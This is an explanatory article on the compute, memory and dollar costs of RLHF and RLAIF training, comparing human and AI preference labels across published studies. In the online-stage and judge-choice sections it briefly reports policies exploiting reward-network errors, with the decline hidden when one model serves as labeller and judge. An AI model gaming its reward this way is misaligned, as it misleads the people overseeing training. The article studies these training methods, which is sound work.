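# The compute costs of alignment training with a labeller, a reward network and online reinforcement learning

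## The pipeline and how its cost is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first and longest training, mostly on text from the web, teaches it to continue documents. Answering questions helpfully is a different skill, which developers teach with further training. One of the standard methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores more highly. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large language model compares the answers instead of people, and the other steps are the same.

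The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of their version with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Extra training of this kind can be an efficient way to improve answers compared with the initial training, but it uses several resources, measured in different units, and a method that uses less of one can easily use more of another.

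### One prompt from start to finish

The language model being aligned is called the *policy*. Before RLHF, developers usually train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use a prompt that asks who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and recommends checking a current source. The *labeller*, meaning the person or model that decides which answer is better, chose the second. The prompt, the two answers and the label make one *preference pair*. (Two different models wrote these particular answers. In the usual pipeline the policy generates both.)

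The pair goes to the *reward network*. This is typically a language model without its final word-predicting layer, and with a small new layer that outputs a single number. Training it requires some rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with scores r that differ by Δ, it sets

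$$\text{probability of the labeller's choice} = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and the loss that training minimises is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose the network starts by scoring the Zuma answer 1 and the Ramaphosa answer 0. The formula then gives the labeller's choice, the Ramaphosa answer, a probability of 0.27, for a loss of 1.31. Updates raise the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. If the two scores are swapped, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

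The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all scores so that the example answers written by their labellers averaged zero. They also had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and putting all 36 in one batch let them run each answer through the reward network once instead of eight times. This reduced computation and stopped the network from overfitting.

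The *online stage* begins after the reward network has been trained. The policy receives a new prompt and generates one answer, called a *rollout*. The reward network scores the finished answer. A *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, computes its own probability for each token of the same answer.

The reference model is there because the reward network only approximates the labeller, and a policy that optimises the score alone tends to exploit the errors. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of summarisation and dialogue, had to strip stray full stops and spaces from the ends of their policies' summaries, possibly a mild case of this. So the objective contains a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

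$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the log-probability of an answer under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own answers. For example, if a rollout scores 2.0, its log-probability is −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, and β is 0.05, then the penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.5.

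Whether a reward of 1.5 is good depends on the prompt, since some prompts are easy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of the classic pipeline, therefore trains a *critic*, a second network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. If the critic predicted 1.2, the rollout did 0.3 better than expected, and the update makes its tokens more probable, within limits that PPO places on each step. PPO then updates the critic too, because the quantity the critic predicts shifts every time the policy changes. The cycle repeats with the next batch of prompts.

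### Three steps or two stages

Ouyang and colleagues count three steps: SFT, reward-network training and reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) counts the same three in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Liu and colleagues describe the same three-part pipeline but call it "two-stage RLHF", because preferences are used only after SFT. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists two components. These sources describe the same process and differ only in how they count its steps. The two-stage count is more convenient for comparing compute use, because SFT takes about the same compute whichever alignment method follows and so rarely affects the choice between methods.

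Engineers also use "stage" for the phases inside a single online iteration, which causes further confusion. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call these phases generation, assessment and training in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*.

### Counting arithmetic and memory

The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. Running text through a network is called a forward pass. It uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with N parameters requires about 2N FLOP per token. A training step also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. This adds about 4N FLOP per token, for a total of about 6N.

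Both figures leave out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the text. In Besta and colleagues' formula for a forward pass, it is 2 × layers × width × length per token. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this adds 2% at 1,000 tokens and about 60% at 32,000. The 2N rule is therefore accurate enough for chat answers but substantially underestimates the compute for long chains of reasoning.

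A frozen model needs little more memory than its weights take up, at 2 bytes each in 16-bit precision. A model in training is usually updated with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Each parameter then takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and 8 for two 32-bit running averages that Adam maintains.

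Applied to PPO with four models of 7 billion parameters each, the rules give this:

| Model | Job during the online stage | FLOP per rollout token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates, then trains | 2N + 6N | 112 GB |
| Critic | Predicts reward, then trains | 2N + 6N | 112 GB |
| Reward network | Scores (frozen) | 2N | 14 GB |
| Reference model | Gives token probabilities (frozen) | 2N | 14 GB |
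| Total | | 20N | 252 GB |

Nvidia's H100, a common training GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so this set-up needs four of them even before counting the memory for intermediate results and the text being generated. The table also assumes one training pass over each rollout. PPO implementations often make several, and each extra pass adds 12N.

The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues paired a 6-billion-parameter reward network with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and started the critic from that reward network. By the rules above, the two smaller models then account for about 3% of the online arithmetic, compared with half if they were as large as the policy. They chose the smaller reward network partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

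### From FLOP to GPU-hours to dollars

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The conversion is

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the job actually reaches. An H100 peaks at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a decent figure for training, one GPU-hour buys about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

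For 100,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, the four 7-billion-parameter models from the table use 10⁸ tokens × 20 × 7 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, ignoring the prompts. This takes about 10 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation.

This is too optimistic, because generation does not run at 40% utilisation. Each new token depends on the one before it, and for every token the GPU has to fetch all the weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with them. If utilisation during generation is 5%, generation takes about 8 GPU-hours and everything else about 9, so a tenth of the arithmetic takes nearly half the time. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure varies a lot with how many answers the GPU generates at once.

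Converting GPU-hours to dollars means multiplying by a rental price, which varies considerably. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 from an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53, which was 29% higher in the same week. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported unsold servers and falling rates. At $2.74, the 17 GPU-hours above cost $46. An estimate in GPU-hours stays useful longer than one in dollars, so it makes sense to keep both.

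### Costs that come once and costs that come with every rollout

The pipeline's total cost has a simple shape:

$$\text{total} = \text{labels} + \text{reward-network training} + (\text{number of rollouts} \times \text{cost per rollout})$$

The first two terms are one-off. The last term covers generation, scoring and updates, which repeat throughout the run.

For their summarisation task, Lee and colleagues published most of the figures needed for this calculation. They had about 92,000 comparisons and trained the reward network on them for two or three passes. They then trained the policy on roughly 117,000 Reddit posts, going through the set eight times. At one answer per post on each pass, that is about 935,000 rollouts, or ten for every label. Their algorithm was simpler than PPO but used the same four kinds of model, all based on the smallest size of Google's PaLM 2, so the 6N and 20N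 figures still apply. The online stage therefore takes six to eight times as much arithmetic as reward-network training.

At that ratio, eliminating reward-network training would cut the combined arithmetic by about an eighth. Cutting the arithmetic per rollout by 15% would save slightly more. The distinction between one-off and per-rollout compute matters because savings per rollout grow with the length of the run, while a one-off saving is limited to the compute that item uses.

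The order can reverse when costs are measured in dollars. For a 7-billion-parameter policy and 1,000-token rollouts, 935,000 rollouts cost about $430 at the rates used above, and 92,000 human labels at half a cent each would cost more than that. The order can change again with scale, because a larger policy with longer answers raises the recurring cost but not the price of a label. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that AI labels in RLAIF reduce the cost of annotation, but the compute cost of training the policy and critic remains. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a systems paper, states that the online stage's repeated generation, scoring and updating dominate the overall training cost.

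Labelling and reward-network training are not always one-off costs. The reward network learns from answers that the early policy generated, and these resemble the policy's current output less and less as training changes it. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons, training a new reward network and then training a new policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes continual revision of preference data and reward models as normal in production. Labelling and reward-network training then recur every round, which is still far less often than rollouts.

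Some methods reduce one part of the pipeline's compute but increase another. A *generative judge*, a language model that assesses each rollout in place of a trained reward network, removes the need for labels and reward-network training but adds a call to a possibly much larger model for every rollout. It therefore seems to need little compute in a short run but may need a lot in a long one.

### Why the measures disagree

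Which of two methods ranks better can depend on whether they are compared by arithmetic, memory, elapsed time or money. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. By the table's rules, it needs 12N FLOP per token and 140 GB, against 20N and 252 GB for PPO. But if GRPO generates two answers to each prompt where PPO generates one, its arithmetic per prompt rises to the equivalent of 24N, which is more than PPO's, though it still needs less memory.

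Elapsed time depends on what has to happen in sequence. Besta and colleagues distinguish *work*, the total number of operations, from *depth*, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Removing the critic greatly reduces the work but doesn't reduce the depth of generation, because token 500 of an answer can't be generated before token 499, however many GPUs are available. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without rollouts, which removes that chain from the training loop.

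GPU-hours and calendar time also differ in real runs. Lambert reproduces the schedule for Olmo 3 Think, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its SFT sweep ran four jobs in parallel, each on 256 GPUs, for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. A later reinforcement learning run with automatically checkable rewards used 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. It used three times the GPU-hours but took fourteen times as long. The reinforcement learning run would cost between $310,000 and $400,000 at October 2026 H100 rates, but Lambert still describes the extra three weeks as mattering more for the time they took than for the total compute they used.

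## Paying for preference labels: people and large labeller models

Labels come first in the pipeline, and their price varies more than any other item's. Using September 2023 prices, which are now out of date, Lee and colleagues estimated that one label cost $0.67 from a person and about $0.06 from a large language model. At those prices, labelling their 92,000 summarisation pairs would cost about $62,000 with people or a little over $5,000 with a model. The online stage that followed would cost roughly $430 for a 7-billion-parameter policy, far less than either set of labels.

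### How a model labels a pair

The labelling prompt that Lee and colleagues used has up to four parts: instructions, a few worked examples (optional), the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The natural next token is then "1" or "2". The labeller doesn't have to write anything, because its log-probabilities for those two tokens, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, already contain the preference:

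$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1$$

If the Zuma answer about the South African president is listed first and the Ramaphosa answer second, log-probabilities of −1.0 for "1" and −0.6 for "2" give the Ramaphosa answer a preference of 0.60.

Part of that number may come from the order of the two candidates. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, their largest labeller, PaLM 2 Large, picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it was the first position. Smaller labellers repeated a position more often. Lee and colleagues therefore called the model twice for each pair, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, its final label is 0.75.

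This is a soft label, whereas a person who picks one answer gives a hard one. With a soft label q for answer A over answer B, and a score difference Δ between them, the reward network's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

For a soft label of q = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the score difference Δ is ln 3, or about 1.1. The loss has no minimum for a hard label, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

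The labeller can also write a short explanation of which answer is better before scoring them. The prompt, the explanation and the ending are then fed back to it for scoring. Detailed instructions and reasoning together raised agreement with human labels on summarisation from 76.1% to 78.0%. Worked examples mostly lowered agreement. Eight of them cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%, though two examples helped when the task was to spot harmful answers. Examples also lengthen every prompt, so leaving them out usually saves money.

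On summarisation pairs where the human annotator was confident, the labeller model agreed with the annotator 78% of the time. People agreed with each other on 73–77% of the summarisation pairs, but the confident pairs are presumably easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On helpful dialogue, the best prompt reached 69.1% agreement.

An increase of two percentage points in agreement with human preferences may still be worth paying for. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0% agreement. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers only one pair of policies.

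### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes, so a label costs

$$\text{price per label} = \text{calls} \times (T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where T is the number of tokens per call and p the price per token. On summarisation, Lee and colleagues averaged 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. They labelled with PaLM 2 but used the price of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens:

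$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) = \$0.057$$

Input accounts for 87% of this, which is typical of labelling, where the model reads a lot and writes little.

The calculation leaves out a second pass through the model. With reasoning, each ordering of the pair needs one call to write the explanation and another to score the pair, and the scoring call reads all 891 tokens again. At the full input price, this adds $0.053 and brings the total to $0.11. The model is then six times cheaper than the person, while Lee and colleagues estimate that it is over ten times cheaper. Many providers charge less for a prompt they have just processed, which would remove most of the added cost.

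Prices from 2026 give very different answers depending on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of annotators who mark what a review praises or criticises, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. It puts a self-hosted model at $0.05–$0.25 per million. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used July 2026 prices from the hosting company Groq for Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. (Groq has since dropped those prices from its list.) Here are the same two calls of 830 and 61 tokens at each rate:

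| Labeller | Date of price | Per label | 92,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2023 | $0.057 | $5,255 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | May 2026 | $0.055 | $5,093 |
| Qwen-3-32B, hosted | July 2026 | $0.00055 | $51 |
| Self-hosted, upper estimate | May 2026 | $0.00045 | $41 |

An expensive model in 2026 costs the same per label as GPT-4 did three years earlier, while a mid-sized open model costs a hundredth as much. The table understates the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro, because the model reasons at length before it answers and that reasoning is billed as output. For a budget of about 10,000 tokens per example, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates a cost of $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 for the self-hosted model. The gap between these two AI labellers is about 140-fold, much wider than the gap between Lee and colleagues' model and their human labeller.

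### What a label from a person costs

The $0.67 was based on the list price of Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged $90–$129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, and on an average length of 304 words for a Reddit post with two summaries.

Hiring crowdworkers directly cost less. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, an early project on replacing human annotators with simulated ones, paid a median of $21 an hour and spent $3,000 on 10,000 preference pairs. That is $0.30 a pair, or about 51 seconds of work at the median wage. Short texts cost even less to label. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to check German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. This came to $0.083 per comment, and a quarter of the bill went to the recruitment platform. GPT-5.2 labelled the same kind of comment for about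 $0.001 through OpenAI's discounted batch service. The comments had a median length of 14 words and needed only two yes-or-no answers, so neither price applies to comparing two long answers.

These are prices per label bought, and some labels turn out to be unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) studied whether "they" in Reddit comments means one person or several. Crowdworkers nominally cost $0.41 per label, but Hartmann excluded 23 of the 41 workers as too inattentive, which raised the price to $0.93 per usable label. Local linguistics students cost $0.69 and were more accurate (81% against 69%), though the group was too small for the difference in accuracy to be statistically significant.

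Expert labels cost more. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a page by a company that recruits people for AI training work, gives an average of $31 an hour in early 2026 and more than $100 at the top. Mercor's April 2026 job advert, *Data Annotator*, offered $40–$45 an hour. The analyst firm Sacra puts Mercor's average expert earnings above $85 an hour and says contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay. That implies customers pay roughly $120–$140 an hour.

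To turn this into a price per label, one has to know how long a label takes:

$$\text{price per usable label} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per label}}{\text{share of payment reaching the worker} \times \text{share of labels kept}}$$

The advertised pay of $40–$45 an hour works out to $0.87–$0.98 per label for the customer, assuming that each label takes 51 seconds, as in *AlpacaFarm*, that workers receive 65% of what the customer pays, and that every label is kept. On the same 65% share, an expert paid $85 an hour who spends five minutes comparing two technical answers costs the customer about $11. Five minutes is a guess, and checking a long proof or a large code change could take an hour. At $11 each, 92,000 labels would cost about a million dollars.

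Buying human data at scale also requires a large minimum purchase. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert describes a typical contract as about $500,000, delivered in batches, with much of the first batches thrown out while buyer and vendor settle what they want. Vendors have limited supply and favour customers with big budgets. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mentions data costs of over $10 million for fine-tuning. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that high-quality human data for this stage of training costs more than the marginal compute. That estimate covers all human data, including answers and problems that experts write from scratch, so it doesn't show that preference labels alone cost more than compute.

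In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while student annotators took several weeks. That delay matters more for a team that wants fresh labels after every round of training than for one that labels once.

### Whether the cheaper labels train an equally good model

Lee and colleagues compared preference labels from people with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a model much larger than the policy being trained. Both labelled the same answer pairs for the same prompts. The researchers then trained a reward network and a policy on each set of labels and asked people to judge the results.

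| Judged by people | RLAIF | RLHF | SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% | |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% | |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% | |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparison, people preferred the RLAIF summaries to the RLHF ones 50% of the time. Both trained policies wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the SFT model's, and people tend to like longer ones. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the policies' gain over the SFT model but leaves AI and human labels about equal.

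Training with AI labels gave a harmlessness score 12 points higher than training with human labels, a statistically significant difference. A policy that refused every request would score 100%, so this score does not measure usefulness.

The reward network trained on human labels matched unseen human choices more often than the one trained on model labels, at 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, but the final policies tied. Choosing labels by comparing only the reward networks would have meant paying ten times as much for human labels without getting a better policy.

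*AlpacaFarm* reports a less favourable result. Dubois and colleagues prompted OpenAI models to imitate crowdworkers, at a cost of $6–$12 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for human labels. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. The researchers then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on human labels or on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and had people compare its outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. The policy won 55% of comparisons with human labels and 50% with GPT-4 labels, up from 44% for the SFT model, so the GPT-4 labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. With 805 test prompts, the five-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the difference is probably real, but not certain. GPT-4 is also far behind the labeller models available now.

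Dubois and colleagues also built a version of their simulator that flipped a quarter of its labels at random, to mimic the inconsistency of real people. In the same experiment, a policy trained on those labels had a 43% win rate, no better than with SFT alone.

Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than synthetic ones (Manning's chapter summary). A larger dataset averages out noise but not bias, so buying more labels from the same model helps less and less. We would therefore expect AI-labelled data to improve a policy quickly and then stop improving it.

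### Spending the same money on each

Banerjee and colleagues tested something close to that prediction by giving both sides equal budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, whereas earlier comparisons had given them equal numbers of examples. They also tested human data alone at $13,000.

The experiments used three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on helpful dialogue and on summarisation. Training consisted of SFT on the preferred answers followed by DPO, without a reward network. Both stages used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the main weights frozen. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

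For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and both candidate answers, and Qwen-3-32B labelled them. This cost $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. The authors put a human pair at $1.30, so equal budgets buy very unequal amounts:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
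| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen and fell for Olmo, from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 tier. HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets, barely changed the models' win rates at those budgets. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The crossover could be anywhere between $1,000 and $13,000, because there are no helpfulness results for budgets in between.

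On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and a small human dataset can be worse than none. Qwen's win rate started at 41%, fell to 20% after 230 human examples, and took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover. At 12,000 examples and $15,600 it reached 53%, still well below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

Preference data from people wasn't always good either. One of the human datasets, SHP, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Filtering by topic and by score didn't fix this.

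Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data nearly always worked less well than spending it all on the better of the two. At a total of $13,000, 95–99% of the money went to human data and the rest to synthetic data. Even the 99% split contains slightly more synthetic examples than human ones, because synthetic helpfulness pairs are about 130 times cheaper. For Llama on summarisation, every mixture won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining human and AI labels on summaries, with a 71% win rate over SFT for the combination and 74% for human labels alone. Neither study tested spending the human money on the pairs that are hardest for the model, which might work better than choosing pairs without regard to difficulty.

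However, the experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in their answers as well as their labels. The synthetic answers came from an instruction-tuned model, and SFT on the preferred ones teaches the new model to copy them. The SHP answers were forum comments. Some of the synthetic data's advantage must come from the answers themselves, so a team that already has its pairs and only needs labels should expect a smaller advantage. Lee and colleagues' design is closer to that team's situation.

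### Thirty-two votes for one label

The synthetic data could have been much cheaper. The helpfulness dataset cost $1,068, of which $1,053 went on judging and less than $16 on writing the conversations. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair 32 separate times, in random order, and took the majority judgement. The 105,882 pairs required 3.4 million judgements, each costing about $0.0003 and using around 280 input tokens and 390 output tokens.

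Two votes per pair, one in each order, would have cost $66, bringing the cost of the whole dataset to about $81, or $0.0008 per pair. By the same calculation, the summarisation dataset would have cost about $145 instead of $2,124.

It is hard to say whether the other 30 votes improved the labels, because the experiments didn't include a model trained on labels with fewer votes. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, and 88.1% did on a summarisation pair, so a single vote would have given the same label about nine times in ten. For the remaining tenth, the majority is more stable than a single vote, but not necessarily closer to what people prefer.

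Lee and colleagues found that repeated sampling lowered the labeller's agreement with people. Agreement was 78.0% when the labeller generated one explanation for each order of the two responses, always choosing the most probable token. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations gave between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the lowest figure at the most random setting. Using 16 samples instead of 4 changed agreement by no more than 0.4 points.

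The result for 32 votes isn't conclusive. Random sampling may have made each explanation worse in a way that averaging couldn't fix, and PaLM 2's explanations were much shorter than Qwen's. But the evidence for reversing the order is much stronger than the evidence for voting many times. A reasonable default is two calls per pair, with more votes only if a small set of human labels shows that they help.

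### How far the price comparison holds

The $1.30 human price is the weakest number in Banerjee and colleagues' comparison. They derived it from a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers from a model. Writing such attempts is different work from choosing between two answers. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but the human prices above vary much more widely.

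At *AlpacaFarm*'s $0.30 per pair, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $3,000. Human data would then become competitive on helpfulness at a much lower budget, though synthetic data would still be better at a few hundred dollars, and human data would still do worse on summarisation. At $11 per pair, expert labels for the same 10,000 pairs would cost about $110,000. They might well be better than the labels in these datasets, especially on technical questions that the labelling model gets wrong, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't test that.

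The price on the AI side could be misleading in the other direction. Hartmann argues that AI companies sell access at a loss, so users pay less than the true cost. Outsiders can roughly check this for an open-weight labeller. By the 2N rule, the helpfulness judging took 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation for reading and 5–10% for writing, that would take about 280 to 515 GPU-hours, or $760 to $1,410 at $2.74 an hour. The $1,053 at Groq's prices is within that range, so there is no sign of a large subsidy. Outsiders can't do the same check for a closed model such as GPT-5.2 Pro, because its size is secret.

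The choice of judge is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues used people to decide the winners, but Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge. To check the AI judge, two of the authors each labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them on 72% and 76% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 80%. On summaries, the judge agreed with them on 78% and 66%, and they agreed with each other on 60%. With so few comparisons, these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

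For summaries, the judge's instructions also put clean format and brevity ahead of content. Models trained on human data wrote 213 tokens on average and those trained on synthetic data wrote 92, so length may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because models trained on mixtures wrote only 37 tokens and still did worse than those trained on synthetic data.

Dubois and colleagues found that using the same model as labeller and judge can hide a decline in the policy. With human labels and human judges, policies improved for a while and then got worse as they learned to exploit the reward network. With GPT-4 in both roles, the decline never appeared, which would have led a team to keep training long after it should have stopped. Banerjee and colleagues lowered this risk by using different models for labelling and judging, but two language models can still share preferences that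 people don't have. Human judges aren't very expensive at this scale. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 prompts.

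## Using a smaller labeller, fewer labels or automatic checks

A label from a frontier model costs about a hundred times as much as one from a mid-sized open model, so using a smaller labeller is an obvious way to save money. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on summarisation, showing each model every pair of summaries in both orders.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Pairs where it chose the same position twice | Estimated agreement on the other pairs |
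|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | 84% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | 79% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a labeller's averaged label is right half the time when it picks the same position twice. For the smallest model, 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × a = 0.627, which gives a = 0.79. On that assumption, the smallest labeller is about as good as the middle one when the content of the answers decides its choice. Its overall score is much lower because position decides its choice on more than half the pairs.

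### Why worse labels may cost the policy little

Lee and colleagues also trained a policy on labels from the smallest model, which was the same size as the policy. People preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after correction for length both rates were 59%.

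A 15-point drop in agreement therefore led to a loss of at most three points. One reason is that labels are averaged over both orders, so a pair that the labeller judges by position gets a soft label near 0.5, which has little effect on the reward network in either direction.

The other reason is that random errors cancel out over many pairs. If a labeller is right with probability p and its errors are random, the average signal in its labels shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1, while the noise in each label stays about the same. The number of labels needed for a given precision then grows as

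$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

The smallest model agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time and the largest 78.0%, so matching the largest would take 4.9 times as many labels from the smallest. The smallest model's 92,000 labels would be worth about 19,000 from the largest, which may still be plenty for summarising Reddit posts. The reward network trained on the smallest model's labels matched 66.4% of held-out human choices, so it was more accurate than the labels it learned from.

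The same formula fits the result in *AlpacaFarm*, where flipping a quarter of the labels at random removed the benefit of training. Under it, flipping that many labels cuts the value of a dataset by a factor of four, and *AlpacaFarm* had only 10,000 pairs.

The 68% result is limited evidence because it comes from one task and one family of models from 2023. Summaries are also fairly easy to judge, because the labeller is given the original post. A small model that lacks the knowledge to answer a technical question will make the same mistake on every similar pair, and labelling more pairs won't fix that. Lee and colleagues' results are also mixed. In their comparison of two labelling prompts, a small difference in agreement did affect the policy, yet the reward network used to train the losing policy was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%.

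Replacing a mid-sized labeller with a small one also saves little money. By the 2N rule, a 7-billion-parameter labeller would need about four H100 hours to label 92,000 pairs in both orders, which would cost $11 at the October 2026 price. The same labels cost about $51 from Qwen-3-32B, so switching from a frontier model to a mid-sized one provides nearly all of the saving. The remaining $40 is hardly worth any risk to the policy.

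### Models that label their own answers

The smallest PaLM 2 labeller was nearly the same model as the policy, but the policy had extra training on summaries. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used one checkpoint as both labeller and policy, and the labeller's scores served directly as rewards in the online stage. People preferred the trained policy to the original checkpoint 66% of the time. So a model can learn something from its own judgements, presumably because recognising a better answer is easier than writing one.

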